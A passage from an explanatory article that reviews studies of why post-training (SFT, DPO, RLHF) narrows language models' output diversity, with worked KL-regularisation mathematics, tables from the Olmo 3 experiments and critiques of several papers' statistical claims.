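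The loss of stylistic variety is less consistent in other model families. Li and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three more models on the *New Yorker* stories. Variance fell from 0.47 of the human level to 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.41 to 0.30 for Qwen2.5 32B, but barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B, going from 0.39 to 0.41. On the workshop stories, Llama's variance rose from 0.75 to 1.35. Olmo's fall was steeper partly because its base model started far above the human level, unlike these three. Emotional charge, by contrast, fell in all three families on all three kinds of story.

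## Which stage of training narrows the output?

Researchers have blamed nearly every stage of post-training for chat models' narrow output. They first suspected RLHF, partly because of a mistaken belief about how OpenAI had trained one model.

### The text-davinci-002 episode

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a researcher who writes as janus tested text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Janus asked it "Are bugs real?" many times at a temperature of 1. The model gave almost the same reply each time, that there is no one answer to this question, and it often put more than 99% of its probability on a single next token. The original GPT-3 base model, davinci, continued the same prompt in many different ways.

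Random numbers gave a similar result. When asked for an integer between 0 and 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Other prompts often changed which number it favoured, but it usually still favoured one. Its choices became much more even when the prompt imitated a Python session, so the tuned model could still produce a wide spread of numbers, even though it didn't when asked in the ordinary way.

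Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. janus also changed words partway through a reply and let the model continue. The continuation usually fit the change for a sentence or two, then returned to nearly the same ending. janus called these endings "attractors" and found none in the base model, even at low temperatures.

The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF, but the post now opens with a correction because OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had scored 7 out of 7. A model can therefore collapse badly without any reinforcement learning of its own. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, because the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models. If OpenAI had trained some of those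 with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their habits by imitation.

Other researchers at Conjecture, the company where janus had done this work, then tried some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared. Across four random-number prompts, the base model, davinci, was not consistently less certain than the tuned models. The researchers also re-examined a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, which text-davinci-002 had repeatedly ended with the lawyer walking out. At a low temperature, davinci did the same in six of ten attempts. They concluded that RLHF was not especially likely to cause mode collapse, and suggested that its KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks, might even protect against it.

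One commenter, who had written a lot of poetry with these models, objected that text-davinci-003 was obviously the narrower of the two. The commenter argued that the researchers had measured the wrong thing, because a model can be uncertain about each next word and still end every story with a wedding, much as a chess grandmaster facing a weak opponent has many good moves that all lead to a win. This is a good objection, since a random integer is about one token long and can't reveal a habit that develops over a whole story. But the commenter's evidence was personal experience with the models, which can't separate the effect of RLHF from anything else OpenAI had changed between the two versions.

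### Early controlled studies

Later researchers compared whole outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. In 2024, O'Mahony and colleagues measured each step of a controlled training pipeline in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They separated variety in next-token predictions from variety among finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. This supports the commenter's point that testing single tokens can miss repetition in longer text.

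*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) compared 4,374 stories by three OpenAI models. The oldest, davinci-instruct-beta, had only had instruction tuning. Next came text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, and then gpt-3.5-turbo, which was trained further for conversation. The prompts varied the kind of story and the author's ethnicity, gender, education and sexual orientation. Using a program that groups texts by shared vocabulary, Hamilton found no coherent topic in most stories by the two older models, but many recurring topics in those by gpt-3.5-turbo. That model also kept reusing names such as Amara, whatever author the prompt described.

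Hamilton suspected that too much alignment training narrowed the output. But the sharpest change came between two models that were both trained with RLHF, and the study included no base model. OpenAI had not published enough about how it trained these models for anyone to work out which step was responsible.

By 2025, studies had given several conflicting answers. Karouzos and colleagues cite one that attributes most of the loss of diversity in story writing to DPO, another that attributes the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, and a third that attributes the loss in reasoning to SFT. Each may be right about its own models, because the studies differed in training data as well as in method.

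### Three versions of Olmo 3

To separate data from method, Karouzos and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a copy from every stage. Post-training had split into three lines:

- **Think** models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, and DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
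- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three steps, but their SFT data came from a wider range of sources.
- **RL-Zero** models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

Karouzos and colleagues gave 13 models prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed any reasoning before comparing them. They measured semantic variety mainly by the mean distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

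| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, all tasks | – | – | −7 | 93% |
| Think, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37% |
| Instruct, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37% |
| RL-Zero, stories | – | – | 0 | 100% |

SFT removed the most variety in both full lines, so narrowing can happen before preference training. The amount DPO removed depended on what SFT had left. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, or more than a third. In the Think line, it removed about a tenth of the remaining 38. Ranking the stages by points lost therefore partly reflects their order, and DPO might well have removed more if it had come first.

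The two lines hardly differ on stories. Sixteen stories by the base model had a Vendi score of 6.9, roughly the variety of seven unrelated stories, while sixteen by either finished model scored 2.6. On PRISM, the set of questions about contested values, both lines kept only 22% of the base model's variety.

The finished models used more varied wording to tell more similar stories. On the story prompts, a measure of lexical variety based on the number of different word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model. Some of this rise is probably because base models tend to get stuck repeating themselves when sampled at a low temperature, which lowers the score. A more typical temperature raised the base model's score to 0.36, still less than half the Think model's. Someone who counted only phrases would therefore conclude that post-training had made the stories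 more diverse.

GPT-4.1 mini also preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time, but preferred RL-Zero's only about half the time. RL-Zero kept its variety on this task largely because its training, which rewarded such things as mathematics, code and following instructions, had barely touched story writing. The 93% is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning in general is harmless. RLHF rewards what raters like in an answer, which could easily include a style of storytelling. The average also obscures some large losses. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's variety.

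### What the Olmo comparison can't separate

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the gap between the two full lines to data, and recommend drawing SFT examples from more than one or two source models. The Instruct line complicates this explanation because it started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. The Think model had already lost 62% of the base model's variety when the developers fine-tuned it again on the broader data. The −38 in the table is the net result of both rounds. Variety rose in the second round, from 38% of the base model's level to 62%.

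This result means that SFT can restore variety as well as remove it. But the second round also brought in new sources, dropped the reasoning and retrained a model that had already narrowed, so the number of sources may not explain the increase. The effect was also uneven. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, variety rose from 34% of the base model's level to 93%. On stories it rose only from 44% to 51%, which gives little reason to expect more varied fiction from broader SFT data. On two tasks, instruction following and a set of real user requests, the second round reduced variety further, although Karouzos and colleagues describe the Think model's larger SFT loss as uniform across all 15 tasks.

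Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The lower temperature reduced the base model's semantic variety by about 11%, so this setting did not create the gap between base and tuned models.

Sampling temperature could still affect how much of the lost variety is attributed to SFT. In Thennal D K and Hatzel's test, a higher temperature made stories more varied mainly for the version of Olmo 3 without preference training. If that holds for these tasks, a test at 1.0 would show a smaller loss from SFT and a larger one from DPO. The temperature check by Karouzos and colleagues covers only the base model, so it doesn't rule this out. In the story continuations that Li and colleagues sampled at 1.2, DPO clearly reduced stylistic variety further.

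Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the habit of reasoning first was responsible. They gave the Think models an empty block where the reasoning would go, which made them answer at once. They report that this never restored diversity, but their own results for summaries contradict this:

| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
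| Summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Summaries of BBC articles | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Stories | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Without reasoning, the model's output was roughly twice as varied on all three kinds of summary, but its quality fell. Its summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles beat the reference summaries 50% of the time, down from 98%, so some of the added variety was probably just bad summarising. For stories, quality hardly changed and variety recovered only slightly, so the conclusion that reasoning isn't the main cause of the narrowing still holds.

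Some of the loss of variety comes from models giving fewer wrong answers. To measure the rest, Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety of all answers with that of correct answers alone on tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that narrowing among correct answers accounts for 83% of the loss in instruction following and 57% to 64% in mathematics, but less than 10% on one set of programming problems. This method does not work for stories, which have no correct answers.

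### Can four pairs of models clear post-training?

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that alignment training is not the cause of the recognisable AI style. The study counts 24 features, such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 texts per model. It divides each rate by the rate in a large collection of mostly human text, so a ratio of 1 means that the model uses the feature as often as the collection does. Four base models had an instruction-tuned counterpart:

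| Pair | Mean ratio, base | Mean ratio, tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

Mahapatra is wrong to infer that post-training does not make the style worse because every p-value is above 0.25. A high p-value means only that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. The data may be just as unsurprising if there is a large effect, and the mean ratio more than doubled in three of these four pairs.

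Four pairs are too few for a simple count of directions to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. If post-training had no effect and each pair was equally likely to go up or down, all four would still go up by chance one time in 16, or 6.25%.

Mahapatra instead reports a separate p-value for each pair, without naming the test. If the test compares the 24 ratios, one extreme feature can dominate the result. The tuned OLMo model used headers about 2,100 times as often as the comparison text, and that feature alone accounts for more than four fifths of the model's mean ratio. The header ratio is so high partly because headers almost never occur in the text used for OLMo. They were about 800 times as common in the collection used for the other models. When the ratios vary this much, a test could easily miss a tenfold change. The Mistral comparison has another problem, which is that the list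 of models pairs version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

The study doesn't measure mode collapse in the usual sense either, because a model could put headers in every essay and still write a hundred very different essays. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the answers differed from one another, so both results could be correct.

Mahapatra does show that base models can already have some of the habits people associate with chatbots. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate of "delve into", about 178 times the rate in the comparison text. But the phrase is so rare in the comparison text that a few uses produce a huge ratio, and every prompt asked for an essay or analysis, where "delve into" is more common than in most writing. The Llama 3 base models that Reinhart and colleagues tested wrote much more like people, but they had a human passage to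 continue, and a base model's style depends heavily on its prompt.

### How much is already in the base model?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models acquire a bias towards certain answers in pretraining, and that post-training only reveals or strengthens it. They first tested two families of tuned models, including the Tülu 3 chat models built on Llama 3.1, on the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. The table gives the average similarity between answers to the same request.

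| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers had already converged after SFT. That is reasonable for Olmo but doubtful for Tülu. After SFT, the average distance between Tülu's answers was about the same as Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers with different ideas, though this comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests. DPO then reduced Tülu's average distance by about a third, which is hard to dismiss as minor. The comparison of training stages also leaves out the base models, so we can't tell whether SFT caused the similarity or the base models already had it.

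Two further experiments address that question. In one, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five subjects they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The tuned model still tended to compare time to a river, nostalgia to a photograph and doubt to a shadow. On average, the most common image for a subject made up 39% of the answers about that subject.

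They then added one extra metaphor per subject to the training data and trained the model again. When they added the image that was already most common, its average share of the answers rose to 69%. Adding the sixth most common image had little effect, and that image made up at most 12% of the answers. In a third version, they added images of food, such as time as a sandwich. Even after 14 passes through the data, the model never used them and mostly kept to the images that were common before.

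The experiments by Fortier and colleagues suggest that a model picks up a habit during SFT much more readily when the base model already leans that way. They infer that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one, but in their own follow-up, the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies of it. Those copies were well under 1% of the examples, and real SFT data can easily repeat an idea that often, as the lighthouses in Olmo's training stories show.

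Another possible flaw in the design is that Claude wrote the metaphors in the training data, including the 30 that were supposed to teach only the format. They weren't about the test subjects, but they could still have taught the model to write the kind of metaphor a chatbot writes, possibly with the usual images.

The other experiment avoids this problem because it involves no fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues prompted three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, in three ways. The plain prompt introduced a metaphor about the subject and left the model to finish it. The second opened with three well-known metaphors, such as love as a battlefield. The third began with the words "Sure! Happy to help."

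The plain prompt produced varied and rather messy answers. With the cheerful opening, 87% of Llama's answers compared time to a river, while 85% of Olmo's and 76% of Qwen's called it a thief. Answers on other subjects converged less. For example, the most common image for nostalgia appeared in only 16% to 31% of answers.

So the right prompt can make a base model as repetitive as a chat model, without any post-training of its own. It's less clear that human writing alone produced this repetition. All three models date from after ChatGPT's release, when the web already contained a great deal of chatbot text, and chatbots probably wrote much of what follows "Sure! Happy to help." online. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen more instruction-style text in pretraining, because it converged with less prompting, but they did not search the pretraining data. Testing a base model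 trained only on text from before 2022 would help settle this.

Post-training also seems to change which comparison a model favours, rather than just revealing one it already favoured. Olmo's base model favoured comparing time to a thief, but the published sample answers from all three later stages compare it to a river. For nostalgia, Llama's base model favoured a time machine under the assistant-style prompt, and a photograph after fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues think that a base model may hold several common associations, and that the prompt or the SFT data determines which one appears in the output.

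The base models were also easy to shift away from their most common answers. Three examples based on nature moved the answers towards mist, seeds and gardens. In another test, Fortier and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time after examples that varied in how conventional they were. Rivers and thieves made up 99% of the answers after three familiar metaphors but only 29% after three less conventional ones, with the rest spread over 26 other images. Heuser's test with postwar poems found similar flexibility in form, with Llama 3.1's base model rhyming far less than its instruction-tuned version. The clichés may well be in the base model from the start, but the preceding text can steer it away from them much more easily than it can an instruction-tuned model.

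## Why does preference training concentrate a model on one manner?

Preference training can narrow a model's output even when it works as intended, because the objective turns raters' mild preference for one style into a near-certainty that the model will produce that style.

### The objective and its optimum

In RLHF, developers adjust the model to maximise its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, p₀(y) the reference model's probability for the same answer, and R(y) the reward. The objective is

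J = Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y)),

where both sums run over all possible answers. The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match. A large β keeps the model close to the reference. Notation varies between papers. In some, β is the inverse of this coefficient, so a large β means a weak penalty.

The distribution that maximises J is

q(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

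where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for R(y) and substitute the result into J, which becomes β log Z − β KL(p‖q). The first term does not depend on the model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when p equals q. DPO has the same optimum.

Suppose the reference model writes free verse 40% of the time when asked for a poem, rhymed quatrains 35%, prose poems 15% and haiku 10%. Also suppose every rhymed quatrain gets 0.5 more reward than a poem in any other form. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the quatrains' share by exp(5), or about 148, before normalising.

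| | Free verse | Quatrains | Prose poems | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 32.6% | 47.0% | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 25.0% | 59.4% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.8% | 98.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A reward advantage of 0.5 is a mild preference. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers one answer to another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. For d = 0.5, this is 62%. Training on the choices of raters who preferred the quatrain 62% of the time would therefore produce a model that writes quatrains 99% of the time.

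The penalty has so little effect because it is small even for complete collapse. A model that wrote only quatrains would have a KL divergence of log(1/0.35), or about 1.05, which gives a penalty of 0.105 at β = 0.1. Turning the other 65% of poems into quatrains raises the average reward by 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325. The optimum is just short of 100% quatrains only because the penalty rises very steeply as any answer's probability approaches zero.

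*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability. This is true, but the guarantee is very weak, since at β = 0.01 the other three forms together would keep less than one part in 10²¹ of the probability.

Raising the penalty coefficient β enough to protect haiku would also preserve the reference model's faults. Suppose 30% of the reference model's answers ignore the request and score 2 points lower than the rest. At β = 0.1, such answers practically disappear from the trained model's output, but at β = 1 they still make up about 5% of it.

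### What happens to minority tastes

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, turn the formula into a rule about majorities. If a share s of raters prefers answer a to answer b, the Bradley–Terry difference in reward is log(s/(1 − s)), and the odds at the optimum are

q(a)/q(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × (s/(1 − s))^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. If 80% of raters prefer answer a, and the reference model is equally likely to write either answer, the trained model writes answer a 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which gives exponents between 10 and 100. Those values are comparable only if the rewards are on the same scale, because multiplying both the rewards and β by ten leaves the optimum unchanged.

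Some of this sharpening is useful. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, one of the preference datasets that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. A model should follow the majority when the minority has made a mistake, but if the minority just likes free verse, always following the majority removes a legitimate taste from the output. The reward model cannot distinguish these cases because it learns only how often raters preferred each answer.

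Their remedy starts from the fact that the KL penalty has two parts. It equals the cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the model's answers are under the reference model, minus the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its own probability. The usual objective gives both parts the weight β. *Soft Preference Learning* gives the entropy its own weight, here called η, and the optimum becomes

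q(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(β/η) exp(R(y)/η).

Setting η = β gives back the standard method. In the poem example, keeping β at 0.1 and raising η to 0.5 produces about 51% quatrains, 19% free verse, 16% prose poems and 15% haiku. Haiku become more common than in the reference model because a large η also flattens the reference distribution.

Soft Preference Learning has an effect similar to raising the temperature over whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens each token's distribution separately, so the small risk of choosing a bad token accumulates over a long text. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a DPO model asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor kept naming her Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories broke down into fragments of code. Stories from Soft Preference Learning varied the doctor's name and stayed readable.

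They tested the method on Mistral 7B models. In the chat experiment, they sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of quality against three measures of diversity. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine combinations, and it beat every sampling method they tried in six of them. Two of the diversity measures were ratings by GPT-4o mini, so they share the weaknesses of other model judgements. Quality still fell when η was very high.

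The mathematics results don't depend on such ratings. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level questions, the method's success rate within 128 attempts was 10% higher than standard DPO's and 4% higher than DPO's at a raised temperature. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where the most likely approach usually works. On multiple-choice questions, the new method's probabilities also better matched the model's actual accuracy.

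Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. Their result is better described as showing that one coefficient cannot set closeness to the reference model and variety separately. Removing the penalty would not help, because the optimal model would then give only the highest-scoring answers.

### Typicality bias

In the examples so far, raters prefer one kind of answer on its merits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*Verbalized Sampling*, 2025) argue that preference training also narrows a model's choice among equally good answers, because raters favour familiar text. They draw on psychological findings that people tend to like what they have encountered before and to judge easily processed text as truer and better.

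They write the reward as

R(y) = U(y) + α log p₀(y),

where U(y) is the answer's real merit and α is the weight of familiarity. The base model's log probability serves as the measure of familiarity, since pretraining teaches a model how common different kinds of text are. If the base model is also the reference model, substituting this reward into the optimum gives

q(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(U(y)/β).

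The extra exponent comes from exp(α log p₀(y)/β), which is p₀(y) raised to the power α/β. The last factor is the same for all answers of equal merit, so it cancels when we compare them. This leaves the reference distribution raised to a power greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature for whole answers.

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 3. Applying it to the four kinds of poem gives 57.5% free verse, 38.5% quatrains, 3.0% prose poems and 0.9% haiku. The rarer forms almost vanish even though nobody thinks they are worse.

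Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so on these figures the bias alone would make free verse the default, not rhyme. The bias could still favour rhyme, because the formula strictly applies to individual poems and not to whole forms. Rhymed quatrains are probably more predictable than free verse. If the model spread the quatrains' 35% over half as many equally likely poems as it used for each of the other forms, each quatrain would be more probable than any free-verse poem. The bias would then raise the quatrains' share to more than 70%. Raters who actively like rhyme would also push the model towards it.

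*Verbalized Sampling* takes its main evidence for the bias from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating.

| Base model | Estimate of α | Increase in the odds of winning, per standard deviation of typicality |
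|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 ± 0.07 | 42% |
| GLM 4.5 | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 47% |

Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates of α, at 0.46 and 0.49. A second test used five smaller base models and four preference datasets. The models assigned the higher probability to the preferred answer in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. One of the datasets contains judgements by GPT-4 rather than people, so this kind of bias may not be specific to humans.

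These results show that raters tend to prefer probable text, but not that familiarity is the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear, well-organised prose may also be more probable under a base model, so part of the estimated α could reflect quality. The second test does not control for quality at all. There are no separate results from either test for stories or poems, where the familiarity explanation matters most.

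The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. At β = 0.1, putting 0.57 into the formula would give an exponent of 6.7. For an answer of 300 tokens, the equivalent weight on the total log probability is 0.0019, which gives an exponent of about 1.02.

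The bias still isn't negligible, because the log probabilities of whole answers differ by large amounts. If the reward model reproduced the measured odds exactly, raising them to the tenth power would turn an advantage of 1.42 to 1 into about 33 to 1. The bias could therefore strongly affect what a model writes, but the size of that effect in real training is unknown.

### When the target itself has one peak

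The optimum gives a simple rule for comparing any two answers:

log(q(a)/q(b)) = log(p₀(a)/p₀(b)) + (R(a) − R(b))/β.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) work out when the training target gives a high probability to only one of several good answers. A weak KL penalty with unequal rewards is enough. With a penalty weight of β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as an answer that was equally likely before training.

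Equal rewards can also leave a single peak. The last term is then zero, so the answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where every correct answer scores 1. If the reference model gives one correct solution much more probability than the others, the optimum does too, even if the penalty is lowered to encourage exploration.

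When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β determines how large a reward advantage is needed to offset a lower reference probability. At β = 0.1, a haiku needs a reward advantage of only 0.14 to become as likely as a free-verse poem that was four times as likely in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a toy problem with two good answers, where the formula predicted that both would be equally likely at β = 0.132. The answer with the higher reward but lower reference probability was the less likely of the two at β = 0.15 and the more likely at 0.10.

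A common explanation attributes mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. The objective above uses the *reverse* KL, which averages over the trained model's answers. The *forward* KL averages over the reference model's answers, so it heavily penalizes the trained model for dropping any of them. Textbooks describe the reverse KL as "mode seeking" and the forward KL as "mass covering". *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) applies this explanation to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and argues that researchers have neglected other divergences as a way to preserve diversity.

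GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook contrast assumes a model too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. A large language model can represent many peaks, so either version can have a varied or narrow optimum, and the strength of the penalty matters more than its direction. Their formula for the forward version supports this in the poem example. At β = 0.1, quatrains rise to 88% instead of 98.8%, which leaves about ten times as much room for the other forms. At β = 0.01, they reach 98.7% even with the forward version, so changing the direction does not protect variety when the penalty is weak.

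They also trained Qwen2.5 3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1.0 for both. All but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extremely lopsided, training narrowed the output more than the objective required.

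Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, gives improbable but good answers just enough extra reward to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. With it, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The gains on creative requests were less clear. One version averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for a standard method and 4.01 before training, but both versions remained below the starting model on the embedding measure of semantic diversity.

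### Repetition costs nothing

The expected reward Σ p(y) R(y) counts each answer y separately, so it doesn't penalize a model for repeating itself. A rater comparing two poems can't tell that the model has already given the same poem to a thousand other users, and a reward model that scores one poem at a time doesn't have that information either. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues identify the same problem in image generators, which converge on a few high-scoring kinds of picture when the reward depends only on the quality of single images.

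Only the entropy part of the KL penalty counteracts this concentration, and some developers leave the penalty out. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the final reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 used no KL penalty. Without the penalty, the objective is the same for a repetitive model and a varied one with equal average reward, so how varied the model becomes depends on how training proceeds.

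Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training favours whichever good answer is already ahead. In their simplified model, each answer has a score that determines its probability, and training raises the score at a rate of

p(y) × (R(y) − average reward).

Suppose answers A and B both get a reward of 1, with probabilities of 30% and 10%, while the other 60% of answers get 0. The average reward is 0.4, so A's score rises at a rate of 0.18 and B's at 0.06. A's lead grows because the model samples A more often, even though B is just as good. This larger lead then widens the difference in the next update.

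This objective does not always lead to collapse, although Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal. If every possible answer earned the same reward, each would match the average and no score would move. The drift occurs only when there are worse answers for the good ones to displace, and it slows as those disappear. A KL penalty also changes the objective and counteracts the drift, although a weak one may not do so by much.

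They tested the mechanism on a grid with four equally rewarding regions. GRPO, a standard algorithm, settled on one region, even with a bonus for entropy. When they divided each reward by how often the model reached that outcome, which removes the advantage of being common, the model covered all four. The improvement was much smaller on a four-dimensional grid. A grid is also an easy case, because the program can count identical outcomes. Two stories about a lighthouse keeper may share no complete sentence, so applying this correction to stories would first require defining when two of them count as the same.

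### What the theory does not explain

The optimum is where training would end with a perfect optimiser and unlimited time. Real training stops earlier, which is one reason the theory can't predict how much diversity a given model loses. In Olmo 3, for instance, the stage without a KL penalty made little difference to variety on average.

The formula also takes the raters' preferences as an input. It explains how a slight liking for rhyme could become a nearly universal habit, but not whether raters like rhyme or why they would. It also doesn't explain why models write about lighthouse keepers.

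The largest gap concerns SFT, which often removes more variety than preference training does. SFT involves no raters comparing answers, no reward and no β, so the calculations above don't apply. Researchers have proposed several other explanations.

Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) say in *SED-SFT* that cross-entropy, the standard loss, concentrates probability on particular response patterns. This explanation is plausible when each prompt comes with a single answer.

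In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) propose two more specific causes. A model may neglect rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, and it may forget some of the variety it learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers, and measured how much the answers to one prompt overlapped in wording. In the three models that had only been pretrained before this, the overlap roughly doubled for short stories and more than tripled for brief instructions. Quality ratings rose at the same time.

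The researchers tested their explanation by changing the loss. Giving more weight to poorly predicted tokens, which should reduce the neglect of rare patterns, produced more varied answers than the standard loss. So did a loss meant to limit forgetting. But they prove that this second loss is equivalent to standard training with a built-in temperature, which keeps the model from becoming too confident. It might therefore increase variety by flattening the output probabilities, whether or not the model had forgotten anything. The results are consistent with both proposed causes but don't isolate either.

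Klypa and Cherednichenko call the loss of diversity inherent to standard SFT. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) dispute this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measure how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, or how similar they are, both for the model and for the people whose answers it is learning. They prove that the model's result differs from the human one by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. So as a model learns the human distribution more accurately, its variety must approach the human level, whether it started too low or too high.

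Their experiments are consistent with this. Before fine-tuning, three of four small chat models gave matching answers to the median survey question 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After enough training on real responses, all four were close to the human rate on all three surveys. On programming problems, some models' solutions were initially more varied than human programmers' solutions, and fine-tuning made them less varied.

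The two studies probably got different results because they used different data. A survey supplies many people's answers to the same question, so the model can learn how opinions are distributed. Most SFT sets supply one answer per prompt. Alpaca's answers came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF, so a model that learned them perfectly would inherit any narrowness they had. Klypa and Cherednichenko compared their fine-tuned models with the base models, not with the variety in the training answers, so they cannot tell whether SFT itself narrowed the models or the models accurately learned narrow data. In the Olmo 3 results, a second round of SFT on broader data restored some variety, which suggests that the data matters. The loss could still have an effect when data is scarce.

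The theory accounts for default collapse better than for steerability loss, because each prompt has its own optimum. If raters reward free verse when someone asks for Whitman, then by the same mathematics a perfectly trained model should almost always answer that request in free verse, even if it rhymes by default. A model that keeps rhyming must have received the wrong rewards for such requests or carried over a habit from other prompts, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

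## Why do examples in the prompt often fail to override the default?

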